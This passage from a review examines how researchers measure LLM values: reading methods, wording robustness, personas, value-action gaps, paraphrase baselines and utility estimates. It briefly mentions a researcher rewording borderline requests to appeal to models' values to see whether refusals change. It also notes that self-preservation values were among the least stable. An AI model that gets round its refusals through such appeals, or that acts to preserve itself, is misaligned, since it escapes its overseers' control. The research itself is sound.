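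The most careful test of whether wording changes the answers uses political statements. In *Understanding the Impact of Linguistic Realization Choices on LLM Stance*, Huang, Padó and Weeber (2026) rewrote up to 239 statements, changing their grammatical form but not their meaning, for example by putting "organizers should be able to request a certificate" into the passive. They asked two Gemma 3 and two Qwen3 models to rate their agreement from 1 to 7, with 30 samples per prompt. Rewriting a statement moved the 4-billion-parameter Gemma model's rating by 0.63 to 1.23 points, depending on the type of rewrite, and the 12-billion-parameter model's by 0.53 to 0.92. Sampling the same prompt repeatedly moved the smaller model's rating by only 0.24 to 0.42 points, with a similar range for the larger model.

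Huang and colleagues also measured how far apart the ratings of different statements were, which gives a scale for judging these shifts. Two statements typically differed by 2.10 to 2.31 points in the smaller Gemma model and by 1.61 to 1.75 in the larger. If we treat differences between statements as true variance and differences between phrasings as error, and ignore sampling noise, the reliability is between 0.74 and 0.93. So phrasing affects the ratings, but less than the statement's content does. Some of the shifts may be legitimate, because a new phrasing can change what a statement implies. For example, "It is the vaccination certificate that organizers should be able to request" emphasizes the certificate, as if there were an alternative to it.

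### The reading method can matter more than the prompt

Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues (2025), in *Survey Response Generation*, come closest to repeating the comparison of methods on newer models. They had models from the Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Qwen 3 families predict individual people's political attitudes from descriptions, and used eight methods to read the predictions. The answer options appeared as full text or with letters, in original or reversed order. Fleiss's kappa measures agreement between the answers under these four formats, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

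| Reading method | 1–3 billion parameters | 7–8 billion | 32–70 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-token probabilities | 0.34 | 0.23 | 0.27 |
| First token, valid options only | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.53 |
| Generated answer, valid options only | 0.18 | 0.49 | 0.74 |
| Free text, then classified | 0.20 | 0.54 | 0.76 |

The largest models were no more stable than the smallest when measured by first-token probabilities, but they were fairly stable when they generated an answer. Part of the problem is that a reply may begin with words such as "My answer is" instead of an option. Limiting the first token to valid options raised the large models' agreement from 0.27 to 0.53. Shen and colleagues also found generated text more stable than token probabilities when the options changed, in the Llama and Qwen families. However, Ahnert and colleagues did not test sequence perplexity, so their results neither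 support nor contradict its first-place ranking. Their models also had a different task, which was to predict what a described person would say.

Even measurements based on a model's text answers depend on how its tokens are chosen. Libovický (2026), in *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, asked four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters 143 questions from the World Values Survey. The models either gave a score alone or reasoned first, using either greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token, or sampling. Libovický rescaled all answers to run from 0 to 1 and computed the mean squared difference between the models' answers and the average answers of people in several countries.

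When the Mistral model reasoned first and its answers were sampled, they differed from American answers by 0.022. With greedy decoding, the difference was 0.188. For comparison, Germany and Iran differ by 0.069. The model therefore looks much like a Western population with sampling but unlike any country with greedy decoding. The typical gap between the two sets of answers must be at least 0.285, the difference between the square roots of 0.188 and 0.022. That is about two and a half points on a ten-point scale.

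The effect of reasoning varies, so there is no simple correction. Reasoning brought the Mistral model closer to American answers under sampling (from 0.041 to 0.022) but took it further away under greedy decoding (from 0.094 to 0.188). EuroLLM moved further away under sampling (from 0.059 to 0.125). Libovický recommends sampling dozens of answers after reasoning, which would at least reduce the noise from using ten samples.

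### What is known about current models

Shen and colleagues tested no models newer than 2024. Studies by Ahnert and colleagues and by Huang and colleagues show that format and wording still affect the answers of the Qwen 3 and Gemma 3 models from 2025, but neither study compares token logits, sequence perplexity and text on the same value questions. Most commercial models allow only the text method, so the three methods can't be compared on them.

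In *Do LLMs Have Values?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied 106 models, including Claude Opus 4.6, with 150,000 queries each. They represent a model's values as a distribution because its answers vary when the same query is repeated. However, their figures for this variation come from a different task, in which GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 predicted the emoji that belongs to a message. More than half of those queries produced inconsistent answers over five runs.

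Didenko and colleagues tested the values of twenty models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, with 224 short scenarios that each offered two defensible choices, such as a more obedient and a more independent one. They scored each model by how often it chose a given side. The scores moved by more than 20% of the scale when the topic, the model's role in the scenario, the language or the temperature changed. But the ranking of the models remained similar, far more so than chance would produce. This suggests that comparisons between models can be sound even when a single score means little.

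The order of the two options never changed in the main test, though. Didenko and colleagues could classify the options in 141 scenarios with a word-based rule, and in 129 of these the option that counts towards the score came second. A model that favours second options would therefore score higher under every topic, role, language and temperature, and its rank would be stable for a reason unrelated to values. A pilot with both orders showed no substantial effect, but the records do not include the number of scenarios or models it covered. Didenko and colleagues plan to repeat part of the test with the options swapped.

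They also cite evidence from Meyer and colleagues that a steady bias of this kind can dominate a questionnaire. Psychologists often include statements that point in opposite directions, such as "I am talkative" and "I am quiet", and people who agree with one tend to disagree with the other. Across 29 questionnaires, the correlations between the two kinds of statement were between −0.69 and −0.82 for people. For 56 instruction-tuned models they were between +0.61 and +0.81, so models that agreed with one kind tended to agree with its opposite too. Such models would look very consistent on a questionnaire whose statements all point the same way.

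## Whether questionnaire values respond to context and predict choices

Besides changing the format, Shen and colleagues tested expressiveness by adding a country to the prompt and by comparing the readings with the models' ratings of actions.

### Adding a country to the prompt

Demographic prompting adds a description of a person to the prompt. Shen and colleagues used personas from six countries in different cultural groups: the United States, Germany, Czechia, China, Mexico and Egypt. They combined each country with the nine formats from the robustness tests and averaged over the resulting 54 versions of each question.

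They measured closeness to the survey answers with the earth mover's distance (EMD), which for ordered options comes to a simple sum:

EMD(p, q) = |P_1 − Q_1| + |P_2 − Q_2| + … + |P_(N−1) − Q_(N−1)|

P_k is the probability the model gives to the first k of the N options together, and Q_k is the share of survey respondents who chose one of them. Here is an invented example for the question about family:

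| | Very important | Rather important | Not very important | Not at all important | EMD to survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey answers | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| Model without persona | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.75 |
| Model with persona | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.35 |

Without the persona, the three gaps are 0.40, 0.25 and 0.10, which add up to an EMD of 0.75. With it, they are 0.20, 0.10 and 0.05, which add up to 0.35, so the gain is 0.40. The alignment score is 1 − EMD/(N − 1), so it rises from 0.75 to 0.88.

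A reading that starts 0.20 away from the survey can gain at most 0.20 from adding a persona, so a method can look more responsive just because its readings without a persona were worse.

Shen and colleagues tested ten instruction-tuned models with three reading methods each. With demographic context, 29 of the 30 combinations moved closer to the survey answers. In most models, token logits improved the most. Text improved less in Falcon, Mistral and some larger models, including Llama-3.1-70B, and the only combination that didn't improve was text in Llama-3.2-3B. They write in their abstract that demographic context has "little effect" on text, but their results support a weaker claim, since text readings improved in nine of the ten models.

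They conclude that the persona changes the model's underlying behaviour but that the generated text does not faithfully reflect the change. Alternatively, the probabilities of the option letters may overstate the persona's effect if they shift while the written answers hardly change, since text is what users receive.

Invalid answers may also reduce how far the persona moves the reading. They count equally towards every option, so if half of the replies are invalid both with and without the persona, the reading moves only half as far. This effect seems more likely for Falcon, one of the weaker models, than for Llama-3.1-70B.

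### Predicting how a model rates actions

For the second test, GPT-4-turbo wrote ten everyday situations for each value question, guided by instructions and a few handwritten examples. Each situation had to be 10 to 30 words long and could not mention the value. For each situation, GPT-4-turbo also wrote two actions, one for each of two people who answer the value question differently. In the example about a spouse's elderly parents, the first person agrees to take them in and prepares a room, and the second suggests an assisted living facility nearby.

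GPT-4 then checked whether each situation was realistic, whether the value was relevant to it and whether the actions implied the intended answers. Shen and colleagues kept only the items that passed every check. They had two other models repeat the checks on 200 samples. Llama-3.1-70B agreed with GPT-4 at least 99.5% of the time on each check. Claude 3.7 Sonnet agreed on realism in 90.5% of cases. It rejected, for example, a situation in which someone inherits a large sum from a distant relative. Shen and colleagues looked through Claude's verdicts but did not examine every item themselves.

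The tested model rates how much it agrees with or favours each action separately. Shen and colleagues then add up the probabilities at each end of the value scale. In the earlier example, a model gave 83%, 11%, 4% and 2% to the four answers about family, which adds up to 94% at the "important" end and 6% at the other. They pair the 94% with the rating for taking the parents in and the 6% with the rating for assisted living. The test result is the correlation over all such pairs.

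Most of the correlations were between 0.2 and 0.4, but in smaller models and those that follow instructions poorly, they were often negative or indistinguishable from zero. Text did comparatively well in Qwen2.5-7B and 14B, at about 0.4, but not consistently across models. If probabilities and ratings both follow a normal distribution, a correlation of 0.2 means that, of two randomly chosen pairs, the one with the higher probability also has the higher rating 56% of the time. At a correlation of 0.4 this rises to 63%, compared with 50% for guessing.

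The scenarios may lower the correlation. Someone devoted to family might still prefer assisted living because the parents need nursing, so even a perfect measurement of that one value would not be enough to predict the choice. The instructions to GPT-4-turbo also required every action to be appropriate and ethical. If a model therefore rates most actions highly, its ratings will have little variation for a value to predict.

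### The most stable method is not the most responsive

The three reading methods rank differently on the two criteria:

| Method | Stability when the format changes | Movement towards a country's answers | Pearson correlation with action ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token logits | Less stable than sequence perplexity overall | Largest in most models | 0.33 and 0.35 in the two largest models |
| Sequence perplexity | Most stable overall | Smaller than token logits in most models | 0.33 and 0.36 in the two largest models |
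| Text | More stable than token logits in Llama and Qwen when the options change | Small in several models | About 0.4 in two Qwen models, inconsistent elsewhere |

Sequence perplexity causes flattening, which may explain part of the contrast between the first two rows. The last column is a fairer comparison because correlation does not depend on scale, and there token logits and sequence perplexity are nearly equal in the two largest models. Spearman correlations, which use only rank order, are higher for token logits, at 0.40 against 0.33 for Llama-3.1-70B and 0.42 against 0.37 for Qwen2.5-72B.

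So a researcher who chose the method by stability alone would pick sequence perplexity, whose readings respond less to a persona and predict action ratings no better.

### What removing label preferences does

Shen and colleagues also tried to correct the readings for each model's preference for particular labels. For every question, they rotated the options through all the labels under each of the three prompt styles. This separates a preference for a label from a preference for an answer, since only the second follows the answer to its new label.

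Suppose a model chooses between two answers, X and Y. When X is labelled A, the model gives A a probability of 0.80, or odds of 4 to 1. When Y is labelled A, it gives A a probability of 0.60, or odds of 1.5 to 1. If the odds are the product of a label preference and an answer preference, the preference for label A is √(4 × 1.5) = 2.45 and the preference for X is √(4/1.5) = 1.63. The corrected probability of X is then 0.62 in both orders, instead of 0.80 in one and 0.40 in the other.

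The correction made token-logit readings more stable across prompt styles in all 13 models, including the three text-completion models. These are some of the results:

| Model | Mismatch rate before | After | Jensen-Shannon distance before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-7B | 0.574 | 0.403 | 0.310 | 0.037 |
| Bloomz-7B | 0.631 | 0.322 | 0.408 | 0.165 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.599 | 0.270 | 0.473 | 0.268 |
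| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.330 | 0.183 | 0.292 | 0.186 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.217 | 0.175 | 0.194 | 0.142 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.136 | 0.117 | 0.139 | 0.119 |

Falcon stands out because its distance fell by 88% but its mismatch rate by only 30%, and the top answer still changed on two questions in five. For a question with four roughly equal options, a distance of 0.037 means each probability shifts by about two percentage points. Even if only the questions whose top answer changed had shifted, the average shift there would be about five points. Shifts this small can change the top answer only if the leading options are almost tied, so Falcon's corrected readings must be nearly flat on many questions.

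The cause may differ from that for sequence perplexity, where the formula itself flattens the readings. If a model puts 90% on A whatever A stands for, removing this label preference leaves each of four options with 25%. That result is accurate, because the model never had a preference among the answers. Falcon's original readings may also have reflected mostly label preference. However, a mismatch rate of 0.403 is well below the 0.75 that random choices among four options would give, so some preference for particular answers could remain. Repeating the expressiveness tests with Falcon's corrected readings would help show whether it does, but Shen and colleagues report corrected correlations only for the two largest models.

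Flattening poorly explains the results for the other models in the table. If the correction had mainly flattened the readings, the distances should have fallen much more than the mismatch rates. Instead, the mismatch rate fell by 55% and the distance by 43% in Llama-3.1-8B, and both fell by 14% in Qwen2.5-72B.

In the two largest models, the correction also improved the correlation with action ratings. The gains were 0.05 to 0.06 with token logits and about 0.03 with sequence perplexity (from 0.361 to 0.393 for Qwen2.5-72B and from 0.334 to 0.367 for Llama-3.1-70B). This is the best evidence in the study that the two criteria can improve together. But the gains are small, and ten of the 13 models still had mismatch rates above 0.20 after the correction.

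### Does a persona test values or role-play?

A model that answers differently when told to be Egyptian may only be playing an Egyptian. In that case, the persona test shows that the questionnaire can detect a change in the character the model portrays, but not that the model's answers without a persona express its own values.

In *Do LLMs Have Consistent Values?*, Rozen, Bezalel and colleagues (2025) gave six models a 57-item questionnaire about 19 values. People's answers follow a known pattern. For example, those who prize independence tend to care less about conformity. The models' answers did not follow this pattern under plain instructions, but they matched it closely when the prompt included a line asking the model to answer as a person who, say, cares about obeying all rules and laws.

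Giving a model a persona may also change what it reports about itself without changing what it does. Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, asked 11 models about their intentions and then gave them four tasks: a card game that measures risk-taking, a test of whether they give in to a majority, a test of how honestly they report their confidence, and a word-sorting test of implicit bias. When the questions and tasks were in separate conversations, nine of the models showed no positive overall link between their stated intentions and their behavior. Detailed personas made the models' self-reports more consistent across conversations in 75% of model-task combinations, but did not restore the link in any of the nine.

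A stronger test changes the model instead of the prompt. *From Value Conditioning to Behavioral Shift* (Nie, Mai and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters to give survey statements about one value the lowest rating and rate the rest as usual. The models then judged personal conflicts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. In one example, someone who has just got out of debt refuses a friend a large loan. A model trained to rate security low should be more likely to blame that person.

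Nie and colleagues compared each model with a version trained on the same prompts with unchanged ratings. To calculate the gain, they added the change in the probability of the expected verdict, subtracted the change for the opposite verdict and added half the change for the remaining verdict. The average gain was 5 points for Falcon3, 11 for Llama 3.1 and 18 for Qwen3, on a scale where 100 points is a probability of 1. The gain was positive in all three models for five of the seven values with enough test cases, but negative in all three for conformity.

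This suggests that survey answers and judgments rely on some of the same mechanisms, at least for certain values. But the score could also rise just because the model became less certain. A model that went from 80% on the opposite verdict and 10% on each of the others to an even split would gain 82 points.

### From ratings to choices and advice

The action ratings used by Shen and colleagues are themselves answers to a kind of questionnaire, so they measure stated support for an action rather than whether the model takes it. According to *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (2025), many behavioural tests of language models are also close to questionnaires in form, or use items that nobody has independently shown to measure the intended trait.

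Shen, Clark and Mitra (2025; a different Shen) go further in *Mind the Value-Action Gap* by comparing models' stated values with their choices. They asked seven models for their stance on 56 values in 132 scenarios, each combining one of 12 countries with one of 11 topics, and separately had them pick one of two actions. Agreement between the stated values and the chosen actions, measured by an F1 score, ranged from 0.18 for GPT-3.5-turbo to 0.56 for GPT-4o-mini.

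These scores make the gap look larger than it is. GPT-4o-mini's choice contradicted its stated view in only 15.5% of cases. The model rarely disagreed with a value, and the F1 score is much lower than the remaining 84.5% apparently because it treats "disagree" as the category to detect and so doesn't count the many cases in which the model endorsed a value and acted on it.

*Knowing But Not Doing* (Huang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) draws on 3,000 Reddit posts that ask for advice to create 15,000 multiple-choice questions, with each option representing a different value. Ten models and 47 people answered these questions and a standard 40-item value questionnaire, though each person saw only a sample of the scenarios. Across the ten values measured, the correlation between a value's questionnaire score and how often it was chosen was 0.32 for the models and 0.41 for the people. These correlations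 are very uncertain because they are based on only ten values. If the values are treated as independent, the 95% interval around 0.32 runs from about −0.39 to 0.79, so the results are weak evidence of a difference between models and people.

All ten models chose almost identically, with correlations of 0.99 to 1.00 between every pair, so there were almost no differences in their choices for a questionnaire to predict. The choices may depend mostly on which option is sensible advice in the situation, in which case they provide little information about any particular model.

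Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, dealt with this problem by comparing models' self-reports with their advice only in scenarios where fewer than 70% of people preferred the same action. They rewrote items from psychological questionnaires as statements about giving advice, created 2,262 scenarios from them and had three people check each scenario. Then 25 models gave advice in free text, and another model classified which of two actions each had recommended.

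All 25 models rated their impulsiveness below the midpoint of the scale, yet most recommended the impulsive action more than half the time. This is weak evidence that self-reports fail to predict choices, because the midpoint of the scale need not correspond to a 50% rate of impulsive advice, and the scenarios might make the impulsive option attractive. A model's self-report also often failed to predict whether its advice was more or less impulsive than that of other models. This is stronger evidence, because any general pull toward the impulsive option in the scenarios would affect all the models.

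Two other studies also compared models' answers with their behaviour. Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, gave 17 models tests of sexism, racism and morality. The scores did not match the models' behaviour in realistic tasks, and some of the correlations were negative. In *AgentHabit* (2026), 14 models that carry out everyday tasks as agents answered questions about 23 aspects of their typical behaviour, such as what they do when they cannot satisfy all of a user's constraints. The answers only partly matched what the models did, even though each question appeared ten times with the options shuffled to reduce the effect of option order.

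### When self-reports do predict behaviour

Weak correlations are also normal in people. Kocielnik and colleagues cite correlations of at most about 0.20 between broad personality traits and specific behaviours, and about 0.47 between a stated intention and the matching behaviour. The 0.2 to 0.4 that Shen and colleagues found is not unusually low by comparison, especially since their survey questions are broad and the actions specific. The comparison is loose because the human figures describe differences between people, while those from Shen and colleagues describe differences between questions within one model. Having people answer the same value questions and rate the same actions would give a better benchmark.

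Specific questions also predict models' behaviour better than general ones. Kocielnik and colleagues compared a standard personality questionnaire with questions about intentions and attitudes in the task at hand, such as whether the model intends to turn over cards carefully in the card game. They ran each model under 54 combinations of temperature, random seed and prompt. When the questions and the task were in the same conversation, answers to the specific questions had an average correlation of 0.40 with behaviour in the three tasks other than implicit bias, while the personality questionnaire did not predict behaviour.

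Much of this depended on the model seeing its own answers. In separate conversations, the correlation fell only from 0.67 to 0.53 for honesty, but from 0.47 to −0.07 for giving in to a majority. Self-reports on giving in were fairly consistent between the two settings (correlation 0.59), but the behaviour was not (−0.02), and in some models it nearly reversed. Noise in the questionnaire lowers any correlation, but it therefore can't fully explain the drop. Even a perfectly reliable questionnaire cannot predict what a model will do if that depends on the rest of the conversation.

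Self-reports can still predict choices in separate sessions when they concern the specific tasks being chosen between. In *Motivation in Large Language Models* (2026), models first rated how motivated they were to do various tasks, one task per session. In other sessions, they chose between two tasks and had to do the one they chose. The higher a model had rated one task relative to the other, the more likely it was to choose that task. When a model made the same choice twice, it had rated the chosen task 12 points higher on average, but the ratings did not differ significantly when it switched between the two tasks.

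Another approach is to infer values directly from behaviour. In a post on the Alignment Forum, a researcher named Tim ranked the values of several models using their graded answers to 43,960 chat questions that each put two values in conflict. The rankings predicted which value would win in questions held back from the analysis 62% of the time for o4-mini and 88% for Grok-4, compared with 50% for guessing. They also partly predicted behaviour in longer conversations, although that test covered only 20 pairs of values and four models.

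The rankings did not help predict refusals. Tim rewrote borderline requests to appeal to a model's highest-ranked values, and overall the models refused them just as often. The sample was small, with ten handwritten requests plus others that Claude generated. Tim thinks this is because training gives models something like fixed rules about what to refuse, which override their other values.

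## Separating noise from meaningful context

To apply either criterion, researchers must decide which changes to the input should affect a probe's reading. The answer is fairly clear for new option labels or an added country, so the tests described so far could mostly take it for granted. But any meaningful change also alters the wording of the prompt, so part of its effect on the reading may be noise. And for some changes, such as asking a value question in the middle of a writing task, researchers disagree about whether the reading should change.

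### Every edit changes the wording too

In counterfactual prompting, a researcher changes one detail of a prompt and attributes any change in the answer to that detail. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) show in *Compared to What?* that this can be a mistake, because rewording a prompt can change the answer even when the detail stays the same. When they swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical cases, the model DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer in 14.9% of them. When they left the gender alone and paraphrased one sentence of each case, it changed its answer in 14.1%.

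Changing a patient's gender in a text means changing its words. A researcher might replace "he" with "she" throughout or replace "male" in a line of patient details, and these edits may affect the model differently even though they mean the same thing. Epidemiologists call a treatment with several versions a compound treatment. The effect of "gender" has a single value only if every version of the edit has the same effect, which is rarely true of language models.

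Gender could still be responsible for some of the changed answers, even though the percentages are similar. If we treat the two rates as independent, the 95% interval for their difference runs from about −2.4 to +4.0 percentage points.

### A paraphrase of matching length

A fair paraphrase baseline has to change about as much text as the edit being tested. Yang and colleagues had Llama-3.1-8B decide whether patients could manage their condition at home. Paraphrases that changed 5% of the tokens flipped 6% of the answers, and paraphrases that changed 60% flipped 14%. Comparing a light edit with a heavy paraphrase could therefore hide a real effect, and comparing a heavy edit with a light paraphrase could create a false one.

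A language model paraphrases each original prompt, changing the same share of tokens as the targeted edit, to within half a percentage point. If 50 attempts all miss this range, the closest paraphrase that does not exceed the target share serves as the baseline. This way, a failure to find an effect is not due to paraphrases that change too many tokens.

Each prompt now has three versions: the original p, the version p′ with the targeted edit and the paraphrase p″. The quantity of interest is how much further the edit moves the reading than the paraphrase does:

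Δ_i = d(r(p_i), r(p′_i)) − d(r(p_i), r(p″_i))

d is again a distance such as the Jensen-Shannon divergence. A paired t-test divides the average Δ by its standard error, s/√n, where s is the standard deviation of the Δ values and n is the number of prompts. With 100 prompts, an average Δ of 0.010 and a standard deviation of 0.040, t is 2.5 and the one-sided p-value is about 0.007.

Pairing matters because some prompts are sensitive to every edit. Suppose the distances themselves have a standard deviation of 0.10 across prompts. An unpaired test of the same difference would give a t of only 0.7, because the difference is small relative to the variation between prompts. Subtracting within each prompt removes most of that variation.

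Yang and colleagues also found in simulations that distances detect moderate effects that flip rates almost always miss. Like the mismatch rate, a flip rate does not register shifts that leave the top answer unchanged.

### Why the sign matters

Neither flip rates nor distances show the direction of a change. In this invented example, two edits to 100 cases have the same flip rate:

| Edit | Flipped to "see a doctor" | Flipped away from it | Flip rate | Net change |
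|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | 7 | 7 | 14% | 0 |
| Man changed to woman | 1 | 13 | 14% | −12 points |

The paraphrase only adds noise, while the gender swap makes the model less likely to send the patient to a doctor. To detect such effects, Yang and colleagues use a regression in which s is +1 for a swap to female and −1 for a swap to male:

r(p′_i) − r(p″_i) = β × s_i + error

Because s is always 1 or −1 and the equation has no constant, the least-squares estimate of β is the average of s_i × (r(p′_i) − r(p″_i)). This is the movement formula from earlier, with the paraphrase in place of the original prompt. If swaps in both directions are equally common, any effect that editing has regardless of gender cancels out.

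### Which effects survive the baseline

An earlier study, MedPerturb, reported that changes of gender and style influence models' treatment decisions more than human experts' decisions. Yang and colleagues repeated its analysis with the paraphrase baseline, using 100 cases, three questions about the care a patient needs and two Llama models. They swapped the patient's gender, removed it, added uncertain phrases such as "I think" or added expressive language such as exclamations. They ran 120 tests across five measures of change, and five tests remained significant after correction for multiple testing.

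All five significant results concerned expressive language in the smaller model, and none involved gender. Chance alone would produce about 0.5 significant results at the threshold used, so the effect of expressive language is probably real. But the five results are weaker evidence than five separate findings would be, because they measure the same edit on only two questions.

A weaker baseline would have led to a different conclusion. When Yang and colleagues compared the edits only with repeated answers to the unchanged prompt, 14 of 24 combinations of edit, question and model showed an effect. Twelve of those 14 effects disappeared when they used the paraphrase baseline. Many value studies estimate noise by resampling, which measures how random the answers are but not how sensitive they are to wording.

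The baseline can also be too strict. A paraphrase of a medical case may accidentally change the emphasis or make the patient seem less reliable, and a real effect then has to be larger than the effect of that change. With only 100 cases, the test could easily miss moderate effects of gender.

The method does find effects elsewhere. Yang and colleagues gave Qwen3-32B 4,472 biographies of professors and nurses and asked for each person's profession. Swapping the gender changed the answer only 0.7 percentage points more often than paraphrasing did. But the regression gave a β of about −0.5, so changing a biography to female lowered the log-odds of "professor" by about half a unit. If the model were undecided about a biography, this would reduce the probability of "professor" from 50% to 38%. The shift rarely changed the answer because the log-odds typically varied by 15 to 20 units between biographies.

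Value probes need the same control. A sentence that names a country should shift the probe's reading in the predicted direction, and by more than an equally long sentence without cultural content does.

### Utilities from pairwise choices

A paraphrase baseline can show that a change has an effect beyond its wording, but not whether the change should have that effect. A dispute over utilities, numbers that represent how much a model prefers one outcome to another, is about this second question.

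Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, argue that large models have coherent values of their own. They asked 23 models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a set of 500, such as receiving a kayak or a 10% fall in global poverty. Each pair appeared in both orders, usually with ten samples per prompt. They then fitted a Thurstonian model, which treats the utility of an outcome as a normally distributed quantity with mean μ and variance σ²:

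P(x preferred to y) = Φ((μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²))

If two outcomes have utilities with means of 1.5 and 0.5 and variances of 0.5 each, the model should choose the first Φ(1) ≈ 84% of the time, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If one set of utilities predicts most choices, the choices are coherent in the sense that a single ranking explains them.

The fit improved as models became more capable. For the largest models, fewer than 1% of triples formed a cycle (x preferred to y, y to z and z to x), compared with the 25% expected from random choices. The utilities also partly predicted answers to open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire. The largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time.

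Mazeika and colleagues also tested robustness by translating the questions into six other languages, rewording them, adding typos, changing the option labels and placing the questions after long software engineering logs. The utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini correlated strongly across these versions.

A position bias may be evidence about preferences. When GPT-4o had to choose between $3,000 and a car, it chose option A in both orders. With $10,000 it always took the money, and with $1,000 it always took the car. So the model seems to express indifference by always choosing A. Averaging over both orders turns such answers into a 50–50 split, which made the fitted utilities better at predicting held-out choices.

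### The same choices in a writing task

Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, object that these checks change only the form of the question or add irrelevant text. In practice, models usually make such choices while doing a task for a user. The researchers therefore placed each question in one of four writing tasks (a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog script) or asked it without a task (the "neutral context"). The model reasoned briefly within the task and then chose A or B. The researchers collected more than 1.2 million choices from five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6.

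In one experiment, the models compared 15 countries on six traits. Four were subjective, such as which country has cooler people, and two, democracy and life expectancy, were more factual. For each model and trait, Trhlik and colleagues tested whether the choices differed between each pair of contexts. The choices differed significantly in 37% of the 300 comparisons.

They tried other changes on one of the models, Llama-3.3-70B:

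| Change | Significant comparisons | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Writing context | 22 of 60 | 37% |
| Paraphrase | 3 of 30 | 10% |
| Sampling temperature | 8 of 150 | 5% |

Context clearly seems to matter more than paraphrase, but the size of the gap is uncertain. If the comparisons were independent, the 95% interval for the paraphrase figure would be about 2% to 27%. The results from Yang and colleagues are also a reason to check whether the paraphrases changed as much text as the writing tasks did. Mazeika and colleagues found that adding software logs had little effect, so extra text alone may not explain the shift. However, they tested different models and did not let the models reason first.

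The factual traits provide another control, because the country with the higher life expectancy is the same for every reader. Yet context changed the choices in 31% of comparisons on factual traits, compared with 40% on subjective ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave significantly different answers about life expectancy in six of ten pairs of contexts, perhaps because of near-ties such as Japan and Switzerland. These shifts are failures of robustness on any view of values, but they were smaller than those on subjective traits. The average gap in rank between richer and poorer countries (the "Global North" and "Global South") moved by 0.4 positions for factual traits and 1.9 for subjective ones.

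### What a 2.47-fold shift means

In a second experiment, Trhlik and colleagues estimated the utilities of 50 outcomes in each of the five contexts. The overall ranking hardly changed, with an average correlation of 0.96 between contexts, but 61% of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two contexts. Exchange rates, which they define as the ratio of two outcomes' utilities, changed more. For the median pair of outcomes, the largest ratio across contexts was 2.47 times the smallest.

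This ratio would exceed 1 even if context had no effect, because the largest of five noisy estimates is always greater than the smallest. The average shift between two contexts was 1.55-fold. Trhlik and colleagues ran their paraphrase test on country preferences, not on utilities, so it is unclear how large the ratio would be for five rewordings of the same context.

The ratios also depend on the zero point, which Trhlik and colleagues set at "no change". Suppose two outcomes have utilities of 2 and 1, a ratio of 2. If "no change" becomes more attractive by 0.5, the outcomes' utilities fall to 1.5 and 0.5 and the ratio rises to 3, although the model's preference between the two outcomes is the same.

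Mazeika and colleagues calculate exchange rates differently, by finding the quantities of two goods that have equal utility. They report, for example, that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. Their utility curves have the form U(N) = a ln N + b, so raising b by δ divides the quantity needed to reach a given utility by e^(δ/a). With a = 0.5, a shift of only 0.45 in b changes the exchange rate by a factor of about 2.5. These exchange rates could be even more sensitive to context than the ratios that Trhlik and colleagues measured.

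### Does the shift count against the probe?

If values belong to the model, a writing task is a nuisance change and the shift is a failure of robustness. A good argument for this view is that people with stable values also write differently for different readers. A model writing a Reddit post may choose what it expects Reddit users to like, without any change in its own preferences. Trhlik and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate this explanation from a real change in preferences. The stable overall ranking also supports the view that values belong to the model. *Generative Psycho-Lexical Approach for Constructing Value Systems in Large Language Models* (2025) adds further support, reporting an average correlation of 0.87 within each model between values measured from psychological questions and values measured from prompts designed to provoke unsafe answers.

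If values depend on context, an expressive probe should detect the shift. On this view, the neutral context is just one more context, and there is no reason to treat the values measured there as the model's "real" ones. In the utility experiment, only Reddit differed more from the other contexts than the neutral context did. Rankings were also least stable for human life, animal welfare and self-preservation, which are the subject of some of the most worrying claims about models' values. Anyone who uses a model to write news articles needs to know what it chooses when writing them, rather than when answering a bare question.

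*Large Language Models as Superpositions of Cultural Perspectives* (2023) had already reported strong context effects. When the text format changed, the correlation between a model's value priorities across formats fell to as low as 0.05. The lowest correlation in the human comparison studies, which covered adolescence and war, was 0.59. But the models were from the GPT-3.5 generation, and a change of text format is hard to defend as a reason for different values.

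Trhlik and colleagues emphasize that the shifts are systematic. Compared with their averages, all five models favoured the Global South more in video scripts and the Global North more in the neutral context. This rules out random noise, but systematic shifts can still be irrelevant to values. For example, all nine models that Rupprecht and colleagues tested favoured the last answer option, which nobody considers a value.

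The effect of scale is better evidence for the context view. Larger models generally respond less to changes of format, but they may respond more to context. Llama-3.1-8B was the least sensitive to writing context in both experiments, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most sensitive. In *Probing the Plasticity and Correlation of LLM Value Systems*, Tang, Pan and colleagues (2026) used six methods, including direct instructions, personas and persuasion, to try to change the value rankings of eight models. The rankings of large models were much easier to change than those of small ones. This is compatible with Mazeika and colleagues' finding that coherence increases with scale, because a larger model can choose consistently within one context and still change its choices more than a smaller model when the context changes.

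### A test that both sides could accept

On either view, a model that prefers outcome A to outcome B should also prefer an improved version of A to B in the same context. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar tested this in *Incoherent Values?* (2026) with 100 "ladders", each with seven versions of an outcome ordered from least to most desirable. They compared every version with 30 fixed outcomes and checked whether it won at least as often as the version below it.

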